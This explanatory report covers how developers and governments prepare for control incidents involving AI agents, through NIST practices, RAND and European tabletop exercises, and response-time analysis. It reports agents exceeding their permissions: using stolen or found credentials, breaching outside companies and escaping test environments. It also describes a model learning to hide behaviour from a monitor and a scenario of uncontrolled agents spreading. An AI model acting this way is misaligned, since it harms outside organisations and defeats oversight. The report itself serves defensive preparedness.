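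In some cases, even an investigation may not establish whether an AI agent exceeded its instructions. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga describes tests in which Anthropic's models were told they were in an offline simulation, although a misunderstanding with a partner had left the machines connected to the internet. A model that attacks a real company because it was told the company was simulated has, in a sense, followed its instructions. The agencies list exploiting a weakness caused by human error as an example of a control incident, but that doesn't settle whether such an attack was uninstructed.

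The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, the invoice agent might find the manager's login and copy it into its notes without using it. A company that recorded only completed incidents would miss this warning.

### Before an incident

The agencies advise developers to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the controls placed on them. Developers should limit each agent's access to what its task requires, monitor its behaviour, and prevent it from accessing the monitoring system. They should also have severity scores, drills, independent auditors and a channel for reports from outsiders, because an organisation whose systems an agent has entered may notice the intrusion before the developer does.

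Before a training run, test or release, staff assess the risks and senior leaders decide whether to start. One assessment can cover several runs. That saves time, but leaders could approve a risky run as part of a routine batch.

Drills are particularly useful because real incidents are rare. According to the article that Lebanon24 summarises, one developer disclosed six incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, most on-call staff would never have handled one.

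### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Companies should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA. Without a working monitor, staff cannot tell whether an agent is behaving properly.

The agencies want software to stop the affected agent automatically and pause similar ones, so both are pre-authorised actions. Staff then revoke the credentials the agent reached, rebuild the systems it compromised, and remove anything it left behind that could let an agent back in. They also look for the root cause and the flaw the agent used.

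The evidence to keep includes:

- the model's weights and earlier versions saved during training
- the environment in which the agent was working
- time-stamped logs that resist tampering
- the agent's recorded reasoning and its use of tools
- actions that the controls blocked

Blocked actions can show what the agent was trying to do. Investigators may need to rerun the exact same model, which they can't do if the company has continued training it without saving a copy. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model used for cross-checking should come from a different family, since a closely related model might share the fault.

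The agencies ask for this material only as far as the investigation needs it. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to check before an incident whether keeping it would conflict with their deletion schedules and privacy duties. They also point out that the agencies don't discuss legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A company that runs its investigation through lawyers may protect its findings but could be slower to share them with the organisations its agent harmed.

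### Conditions for a restart

The October practices set a higher standard for a restart than OpenAI applied on 7 July, before its agents got out again. Before restarting, a company should:

- rebuild the model, its software and its tools from copies it has verified
- repair the flaws the agent exploited, or report them to whoever can
- check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work
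- show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it

Leaders also record their decision to restart and the risk they accepted, and the company writes an after-action report. A replay covers only the route the agent took last time, so it works best alongside tests in which people and other AI systems try to get past the new controls.

Models still in training need extra care during repair. If engineers penalise a model each time a monitor catches it using a forbidden login, the model may learn to avoid the monitor and keep using the login. The agencies therefore want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. It is difficult to show that a procedure has achieved this, because the monitor can give the same results whether the model has stopped the behaviour or learned to hide it.

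### Whom to tell

A developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including organisations that were not the final target. If an agent uses a university's server to reach a bank, the developer should notify both. It should also share timelines and transcripts with their responders, which could save the bank's team days of work.

The company first makes any reports the law requires, including cyber incident reports to CISA. The agencies also ask it to report control incidents and near-misses voluntarily to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. An ordinary cyber report might identify the server the agent entered but leave out the task it was working on. Officials would need to know the task to judge whether other companies' agents might do the same.

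Voluntary reporting is likely to be weakest for near-misses, because nobody outside the company may know that one has occurred. Congress is considering firmer rules for some incidents. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks but have no regulatory powers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

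The agencies also want companies to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. Neither this nor the other nine practices is a new legal requirement, but according to the National Law Review, they are likely to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If so, a developer's lawyers may enforce them more strictly than the government does.

### An order for real boxes

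Suppose a developer is testing twelve copies of an unreleased agent, each of which runs a simulated warehouse for a week. The agents should have no contact with real companies, but somebody has left email switched on. At each stage, the agencies' wording leaves something for the developer to decide:

| When | What happens | The developer's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday (prepare) | Leaders review one risk assessment for all twelve runs | How much risk is acceptable, and whether the runs are alike enough to share an assessment |
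| Saturday, 10:00 (detect) | Monitoring software finds that an agent has emailed an order for 4,000 boxes to a real supplier | Whether one email is "significant" enough to be a control incident |
| Saturday, 10:05 (respond) | Software stops the agent | Whether "similar" agents means the other eleven or every agent that uses the same model |
| Saturday, 14:00 (respond) | Staff discover that the agent also used a password from an old file to enter the supplier's website and delay a bakery's delivery | How much evidence the investigation needs |
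| Saturday, 14:30 (report) | Staff cancel the company's own credentials, but only the supplier can cancel the password | How much to confirm before calling the supplier, and whether to tell the bakery |
| Wednesday (recover) | In a replay, the new controls stop the email, but nobody can explain why the agent wrote to a real supplier | Whether leaders accept the remaining risk and restart |
| The following week (report) | The company has filed the reports the law requires | Whether to file a voluntary report, and how much to publish |

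The developer could settle most of this in its playbook. It might treat any unapproved contact with an outsider as significant, and pause every agent that uses the model until someone has checked those agents. The developer should call the supplier immediately, because the password still works. The bakery is a harder case because the agent never touched its systems, so the practice on notification may not cover it. But the bakery is still waiting for its boxes, so the developer should make sure the supplier lets it know.

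Leaders can't decide entirely in advance whether to restart a run. The agencies want companies to find the root cause, but they let leaders accept some remaining risk. The playbook could add a stricter rule that a run stays stopped until someone has explained the agent's behaviour. The explanation could take months, so the playbook should also name who can grant an exception.

### What the practices offer the organisations harmed

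The Mitiga executive mainly objects that the document has no instructions for organisations like this supplier. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and that his own count is probably over 80. About half reached an outside party, and none of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent when it was affected.

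The agencies wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, not for victims. They say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. CISA singles out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. A supplier whose website an agent has entered can follow its ordinary intrusion playbook. The notification practices are also meant to help the supplier, because they ask the developer to call it and hand over the timeline and transcripts.

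That answers the objection only if the developer discovers the incident in time. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Under that limit, the 84-day wait over the Medicare portal would leave six days to save the evidence, and Google's warning would probably come too late.

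The Mitiga executive therefore advises companies to keep these logs for longer, make sure developers can contact them, and put notification terms in their contracts with suppliers of agents. This advice is sensible, though his company might benefit from some of it. The contract terms would not have helped the box supplier, which had no contract with the developer. The supplier could still publish a security contact on its website that someone answers even on a Saturday.

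### NIST's workshop report and the planned update

In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop. Participants said that conventional monitoring may miss manipulated instructions or changes in a model's behaviour. They wanted containment to cover an agent's permissions as well as the computer it runs on. Evidence of an incident may be spread among a model developer, a cloud company and a reseller, and participants wanted contracts to specify who must keep it, who can audit it and who must give notice of the incident.

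MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says participants worried about attacks and agent failures that happen too fast for people to respond. In the report, NIST warns that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. These are specialists' opinions rather than measurements, but the incidents of the following summer support several of them.

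NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main incident response guidance, possibly in two parts. Part A would cover cyber incidents involving AI systems. Part B, which is less certain, would cover harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. Part B would be the natural place to cover control incidents involving agents already in everyday use, which the October practices address only secondarily.

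The report has no deadlines for this work. The current version of SP 800-61 took a year to go from draft to final, so companies should probably write their own playbooks without waiting for the update.

### No published exercise yet

Nobody appears to have published an exercise that tests the ten practices. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw on NIST's experience of testing frontier models securely, and that members of an industry group on monitoring and containing agents commented on them. Comments can clarify the wording, but they can't show how long a company would take to find every similar agent or identify the owner of a server in another country.

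In its November report, NIST mentions that a planned community of AI incident specialists could hold tabletop exercises. OpenAI's replay test and project-by-project approvals come closest to a trial of the recovery practices, but OpenAI introduced them for its own reasons and hasn't published results showing whether they made its restarts safer.

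## Government crisis exercises on AI emergencies

The October 2026 practices call for developers to hold drills, but developers can't rehearse government decisions, such as whether to take a city's driverless cars off the road or ask China for help. Officials in several countries have practised such decisions since 2024, mostly in tabletop exercises with no plan to follow. These exercises are therefore more useful for finding missing plans than for testing existing ones.

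RAND, a US research organisation that advises governments, has run a series of AI crisis exercises called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but a common one is an AI system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

### An attack with no known culprit

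*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation.

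The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, somebody has attacked driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible, but players have to recommend a response and suggest how to prevent further attacks.

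The second turn begins a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have started to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown. Players reconsider their earlier advice and recommend new steps.

The four groups had 50 players. Seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while the third group had one government staff member and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

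### What the American players chose

In the first turn, players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A president could hardly mobilise forces against China while seeking its close cooperation. Players also favoured more aggressive action when they were unsure whether more attacks would follow.

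They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

It is realistic to assume that the culprit will still be unidentified after a week. In July 2026, Hugging Face took about a week to learn who had attacked it. That attack involved only one developer, which had detailed records. Tracing AI agents spread across many countries could take much longer.

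In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted to cooperate with China and said a private channel for discussing such a threat should exist before a crisis.

### The plans they asked for

All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors, which doesn't identify the machines to disconnect or the people to call. Private companies own many of the machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Some players proposed building physical off switches into the machines, because a remote command might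 not reach a compromised one. They also wanted estimates of how much harm a shutdown would do.

Smith and colleagues list five playbooks that players wanted:

- messages to the public
- rapid cooperation with other countries
- targeted shutdowns of vulnerable infrastructure
- continued AI research during an attack, so that defenders can develop new tools
- rules for using force against an AI agent

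Only two groups raised the need for messages to the public, and neither could agree on what the messages should ask people to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

The United States already has a plan for part of this emergency in PPD-41, a 2016 directive that gives the FBI and CISA roles in responding to significant cyber incidents. An attack that kills 26 people and disrupts power and water would very probably qualify. Smith and colleagues don't mention anyone using the directive. They invited officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, but don't list Homeland Security, which includes CISA. Some of what the players considered missing may already have existed. But PPD-41 would not have told them how to switch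 off thousands of privately owned robots or given them rules for using force against software.

Other RAND scenarios involve different kinds of crisis. Another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company announces that it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and their advice depended on how much time they believed they had. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass normal government procedures. The scenario involves a strategic choice more than an incident, but officials would again need to check a company's claim quickly. A further *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers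 ten runs of a biological scenario.

These three reports cover 20 of the hundreds of runs, so readers can't assume that the others went much the same way.

### A national champion in trouble

RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to run exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

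In this scenario, criminals are using an advanced model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and publishes its weights for anyone to download. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it has no such leverage over copies of the second model.

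The officials had no agreed threshold for when the attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Copying the American scale of six severity levels would only partly solve this. That scale grades each incident separately, so a thousand small thefts by unconnected criminals might each rank as minor even if the total damage was enormous. A threshold for this kind of emergency would have to count attacks that use the same model together, for example by the number of organisations they hit in a week.

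Acting against the developer was also difficult, because ministers would have to admit that their oversight had failed and accept the economic cost of restricting a company they had promoted as a national asset. It would be sensible to let a minister whose department had not funded the model decide whether to restrict it.

The officials proposed ways to protect infrastructure, from restricting access to the model to staging simulated attacks on essential systems. They found specific, practical warnings to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public alerts or silence. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. Some of the urgency would be useful after the crisis, bringing money and political support for preparations that ministers might otherwise postpone.

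### Depending on the developer and on allies

The European officials could not reliably assess FlowGPT's risks themselves. They depended on what its developer chose to share, and the developer had an interest in making the model look safe. Shamir and colleagues recommend that governments employ their own technical staff to evaluate models, and use public funding and contracts as leverage to obtain information.

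The second recommendation works best for a national champion. A government has much less leverage over a foreign company it doesn't pay. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the access before the Australian government did, and a legal duty to notify would probably have helped Australia more than a procurement contract.

In the second turn of the scenario, government experts could download the open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission, but nobody could recall it. Independent evaluators would be useful in both turns, whereas influence over a developer would help mainly in the first.

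The American players also expected to depend on companies. Many noted that most AI expertise is in the private sector and that the government would need information from the owners of affected networks. Some suggested agreements with AI developers that would let the government call on their staff at short notice.

The European scenario required international cooperation because models and attacks cross borders, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. The American groups also expected trouble setting up cooperation in time. The European players all belonged to one imaginary cabinet, so these exercises didn't measure how long a real negotiation would take. Still, experienced officials are probably right that they couldn't agree on new rules within a few days. Governments could agree beforehand on a contact in each capital, the technical details they will share within hours, and the steps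 each country may take alone.

The two designs have much in common, but the decisions they require are quite different:

| | Robot Insurgency | FlowGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | Four, from spring 2025 | Three, published in July 2026 |
| Players in each run | 11 to 14 officials and analysts | 15 to 20 senior officials |
| Level of decision-maker | Principals Committee, which advises the president | Cabinet |
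| Length | Two turns in two hours | Two turns |
| Main inject | Uncontrolled AI agents caused the attack | A rival publishes an equally capable model with few safeguards |
| Central difficulty | Choosing a response before knowing the culprit | Acting against a company the state has backed |
| Use of a plan | No existing plan tested; players listed five playbooks they wanted | No existing plan reported as tested; players had no agreed threshold for a crisis |

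### Which governments have rehearsed a plan

The broadest comparison of national preparations is World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Its writers graded 24 countries, including the United States, China, Brazil and Ethiopia, on public evidence up to 31 August 2026. The table gives the share with what they call relatively stable arrangements:

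| Capacity | Countries out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Responding to incidents, coordinating agencies, restoring systems and learning lessons | About 40%, so nine or ten |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near-misses | 6 |

So more governments have arrangements to watch for AI risks than to respond to them. The second row combines emergency plans that cover AI, exercises, cooperation between agencies, responses to real incidents, later reviews and checks on repairs into one grade, which doesn't show which of these a country has. Nine or ten is therefore not the number of governments that have a plan and have exercised it.

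The assessment could also miss exercises, because its evidence for them comes mainly from reports by regional groups such as APCERT, a network of computer emergency teams in the Asia-Pacific region. A secret cabinet exercise would not be counted, and the report excludes military uses of AI. The writing group works at Chinese institutions and China is one of the countries assessed, although a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme. The World Internet Conference rightly warns against treating the results as a ranking, because they depend heavily on what each government publishes.

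CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* provides the scenario from the agency's first exercise of 2024 for others to reuse. The second exercise that year used a draft of CISA's AI playbook.

The US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise on 27 April 2026. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), executives from 14 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, joined officials from US Cyber Command. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, designed the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, and players discussed how AI agents could help fend off constant cyberattacks. This exercise included the companies that RAND's players only talked about. But AI was mainly a means of defence here, so the exercise offers little evidence of what would happen if a company's own model caused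 the emergency.

In Washington, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, ran an exercise on 21 July in which members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes their opponent, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An opponent that can react improves a tabletop exercise because players can't rely on it to follow a script. In a real crisis, though, the president's officials would run the response, while members of Congress would oversee and fund it.

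Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Participants explored possible futures for AI and their effects on security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and a basis for more detailed planning. In Britain, former Irish leader Leo Varadkar played the prime minister in a Chatham House simulation, according to Head Topics' *Leo Varadkar Simulates UK PM Role in Chatham House Cyber Attack Exercise*. Chatham House had not yet published its report.

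In October 2026, the finance ministries and central banks of the G7 agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. A Japanese official said the exercises would test existing protocols and help governments revise their manuals, according to The Indian Express's *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. Private banks may take part in some of them. Finance ministries are well placed to run such exercises first because they have protocols to test, but they control only part of what a government would need to respond to an attack on hospitals or power stations.

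| Government | Document covering AI emergencies | Exercise since 2024 | Did it test the document? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | CISA's AI playbook; the October 2026 practices for developers | CISA, Army and RAND exercises, among others | CISA's draft playbook, yes; the October practices, not publicly |
| China | National Emergency Response Plan; guidelines for generative AI | No published results known | Not known |
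| Canada | Not known | One-day scenario exercise | No plan reported |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | Not known | FlowGPT | No plan reported |
| G7 finance authorities | Existing protocols for cyber incidents | Agreed in October 2026 | Planned |

Several of these governments may have confidential plans. CISA's draft is the only government document on AI incidents publicly known to have gone through an exercise, and it mainly covers sharing information.

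### China's four phases

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

In September 2025, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and cover events such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the guidelines follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law. They propose measures for each phase:

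| Phase | Aim | Examples of proposed measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention and preparedness | Make an emergency less likely and prepare the response | Set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires; open channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Notice danger as soon as possible | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests and for AI systems copying themselves |
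| Response and rescue | Contain the emergency and limit the harm | Restrict or suspend the model; report to the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigate without assigning blame; rehearse past incidents and near-misses in tabletop exercises |

The main proposal is to build the first two phases around developers' safety frameworks. Developers would test their models at set intervals. If a model reached a threshold, its developer would apply the safeguards promised for that threshold, such as tighter security or a pause in the model's release. Zhang and colleagues compare this to monitoring for earthquakes.

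China could add the requirement to an existing process, under which developers must register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before release. Under the proposal, developers would also have to have a safety framework and test for catastrophic risks. The framework would include several thresholds above the model's current abilities, so that safeguards were ready before anyone needed them.

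This would give Chinese officials earlier warning, but not the threshold that the European players lacked. A capability test can show that a model could help with serious attacks, but it can't show that criminals are using it or that the damage has become a national crisis. FlowGPT might have crossed a capability threshold months before ministers had anything to respond to. TC260's four severity levels are closer to what those ministers needed, though there is no public evidence of how well officials can apply them.

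The tests also need containment. The Hugging Face attack began with a test of hacking ability, so a prevention measure caused the emergency. A rule that requires more testing should therefore set conditions for where and how developers run the tests.

Another weakness is that companies do not always keep their safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese companies. Zhang and colleagues use this record to argue for legal requirements. They accept that their approach is weaker against dangers nobody has foreseen, and that companies testing themselves may under-report problems.

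Capability thresholds can miss some risks from AI agents, because an agent with broad permissions can delete important data without having catastrophic abilities. In early 2026, after Chinese companies and local governments had quickly adopted OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent, regulators restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security concerns. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. The authorities relied on ordinary warnings and restrictions, and the episode was far smaller than the disasters the thresholds are meant for.

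### What a roomful of players can establish

Tabletop exercises give their best evidence when they expose a gap. If someone who has held a government post can't say who may order a data centre offline, one exercise is enough to show that the question needs an answer. Repeating the exercise with other groups helps separate common problems from one group's concerns. All four American groups had trouble with targeted shutdowns, while only one raised the risk that AI agents might have compromised the telephones and networks responders would use. That risk could still be serious, but there is weaker evidence that officials in general would worry about it.

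Some results follow almost directly from the organisers' scenarios. Robot Insurgency withholds the attacker's identity, so players predictably asked for better ways to identify attackers. The more informative results are that players reached incompatible policies depending on whom they suspected, but could still find steps that made sense whoever the attacker was. The script may also partly explain why the European players depended on the developer. The Medicare case makes that finding more convincing because nobody designed it for an exercise.

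The results also depend on who plays. RAND sought people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and they may take an uncontrolled AI agent more seriously than a real Principals Committee would. Two-thirds of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, who can identify a difficult decision but are less reliable at judging whether a department would obey an order or a minister would accept the political consequences. The European groups of senior officials provide stronger evidence on those points, although the officials were playing ministers and would not have made the final decisions.

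RAND's list of five playbooks from the American exercises is also partly its own analysis, because notetakers recorded playbooks that the discussion only implied would be useful as well as ones that players requested. This does not make the list unreasonable. The organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs, so differences between groups may not come only from the players.

No exercise of this kind can establish how often a response would succeed. Even if every run were a fair and independent test, a plan that fails half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding in all four runs. Hundreds of runs would reduce the role of luck, but the organisers would still choose the emergencies, and players would still only have to announce shutdowns, not carry them out.

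Rich Girven, who works on the RAND series, writes that its aim is preparedness rather than prediction. He also calls the discussions a growing body of evidence on how people reason under deep uncertainty. An open discussion without a score is a reasonable place to start when the aim is preparedness.

A government that already has a plan should set a stricter test. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, specialists advise organisers to choose measurable objectives beforehand, such as whether players escalate the incident to the right people. Brian Donohue of Daylight Security, which sells security services, warns that organisers without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

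Smith and colleagues suggest running the same scenario again and giving players ready-made playbooks to criticise. RAND could randomly assign similar groups to play with or without the playbooks, then compare how many players could name the person with authority to isolate a data centre. If more of the players with playbooks could, that would be fairly good evidence that a playbook clarifies who decides. Testing whether the data centre's night staff would recognise that person's authority would require calling them.

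## Rehearsing responses to events that outpace people

In a tabletop exercise, the attack pauses while people talk. Players can spend twenty minutes arguing about whether to disconnect patient records that an intruder has reached, and the intruder makes no progress in that time. An automated attack would continue during the argument. *AI-Speed Attacks Are Forcing a Rethink of Incident Response* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the sequence most security teams learned, which is to detect, investigate, validate, escalate to leadership, decide on containment, and communicate. That sequence works only if the attacker is slower than the people following it.

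### Where eighty minutes go

Response time has five parts: noticing a sign of trouble, understanding it, reaching someone with authority, deciding and acting. Suppose an AI agent logs in to a hospital's network with a stolen password at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. These times are invented:

| Part | What happens | Minutes | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | An alert appears and the technician on call opens it | 12 | 12 |
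| Understanding | She rules out a doctor who is travelling | 25 | 37 |
| Reaching | The head of security doesn't answer, and his deputy calls back | 18 | 55 |
| Deciding | The deputy asks what will stop working if they isolate the records system | 15 | 70 |
| Acting | The technician isolates the system and checks that it is offline | 10 | 80 |

A tabletop exercise would rehearse only understanding and deciding. The other three parts take half of the 80 minutes here, but they take almost no time in a tabletop exercise because the facilitator announces the alert and the deputy is already at the table.

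Each part needs a different fix. Acting is often the easiest to speed up, because security teams already have software that runs scripted response steps. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated cyber defence, notes that people still judge which alerts are real and choose how to respond. If the hospital lets the technician isolate the system on her own authority, it saves the 33 minutes spent reaching someone with authority and deciding what to do, and the response takes 47 minutes. If software isolates the system as soon as the alert appears, the response takes a minute or two, but nobody has checked whether the suspected intruder is actually a travelling doctor.

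### How quickly attackers move

In the fastest cases in Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attackers took 72 minutes from first access to stealing data. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that these were the fastest 25% of intrusions and that the figure was 285 minutes a year earlier. An attacker that fast would finish before the hospital's 80-minute response but not before the 47-minute one.

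Criminals who break into a network usually move to other machines before they steal anything. The *Global Threat Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) found that this move took an average of 29 minutes from first access in 2025. The hospital's technician is still checking the login at that point. The fastest move in the report took 27 seconds.

Individual attacks can be even faster. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who took control of a company's cloud account before the hospital's technician would have opened her alert. *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (OECD, 2026) dates that attack to 28 November 2025. CrowdStrike's August threat hunting report (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

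These companies sell protection against fast attackers, and they measure time from different events. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the investigations. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the original break-in, so the 22 seconds doesn't measure how fast anyone typed.

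However, Kutscher also reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Saving half an hour on approval makes little difference to an organisation that takes two weeks to notice an intruder. He also does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) finds no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work, and therefore no measured advantage for either. For most organisations, better detection probably still saves more time than faster decisions. Fast decisions can still matter, though, because when an alarm goes off, responders don't know whether the intruder will need five minutes or five weeks.

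### When acting first pays

When an action is pre-authorised, responders don't have to reach a decision-maker and wait for a decision during the emergency. The NSA and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance urge organisations to give security leaders authority as well as resources. How much authority to give depends on four quantities: the chance that the alarm is real (p), the harm an attack does per hour (h), the hours saved by not waiting (d), and the cost of a needless shutdown (c).

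If the alarm is real, acting at once prevents harm of h × d. If it is false, acting costs c. Acting at once is therefore better on average when

p × h × d > (1 − p) × c

Suppose one alarm in five is real, an attack does $2 million of harm an hour, approval takes three hours on a holiday weekend, and a needless shutdown costs $1 million. The left side is 0.2 × $2 million × 3, or $1.2 million. The right side is 0.8 × $1 million, or $0.8 million, so staff should act. The answer changes with p:

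| Chance that the alarm is real | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of a needless shutdown | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $0.30 million | $0.95 million | Wait |
| 10% | $0.60 million | $0.90 million | Wait |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | $0.86 million | $0.86 million | Either |
| 20% | $1.20 million | $0.80 million | Act |
| 50% | $3.00 million | $0.50 million | Act |

The break-even point, p = c ÷ (c + h × d), changes greatly with the other numbers. In the hospital example, letting the technician act alone saves 33 minutes rather than three hours, so with the same costs the alarm would have to be real about 48% of the time. However, she has just spent 25 minutes ruling out innocent explanations, so the alarm may well be that likely to be real by then. With the original three hours, suspending a single account at a cost of $10,000 would be worthwhile even if only one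 alarm in 600 were real, provided that the account was the intruder's only way in.

Filtering out false alarms raises p, but the filter can also discard real attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran invented attacks through a simulated network modelled on Google's. A language model that screened the alerts removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks. In the example above, such a filter would raise p from 20% to about 60%, but hide at least six of every 20 attacks from staff. When fixed rules limited which alerts the model could close, the whole system kept 61% of the attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. A real company should expect worse results, because Canale gave the defenders complete logs with every identity correctly linked.

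### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a shutdown stops the attack. If the shutdown works only half the time because the intruder has a second way in, the $1.2 million falls to $0.6 million and waiting becomes the better choice. The formula also treats harm as constant over time, although a thief may take the most valuable files in the first ten minutes. And it measures both patients' lives and a shop's lost sales in dollars, which a hospital's board may reasonably refuse to do.

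At p = 0.2, staff will shut the system down needlessly four times, on average, for every real attack. Responding to five alarms costs $4 million and saves $6 million, so the rule saves money overall, but managers may well switch it off after the third outage.

Limiting when automated defences may act can prevent some needless shutdowns. *SecODD* (2026) adapts such limits from driverless cars, which may drive themselves only under stated conditions. In its worked example, an approved data migration renames hundreds of files on an important server. Security software mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server, which takes down a customer service. *SecODD* recommends that software be allowed to act only when it has a current list of planned changes and has detected two independent signs of ransomware. It would also suspend that permission after repeated false alarms on the same kind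 of system.

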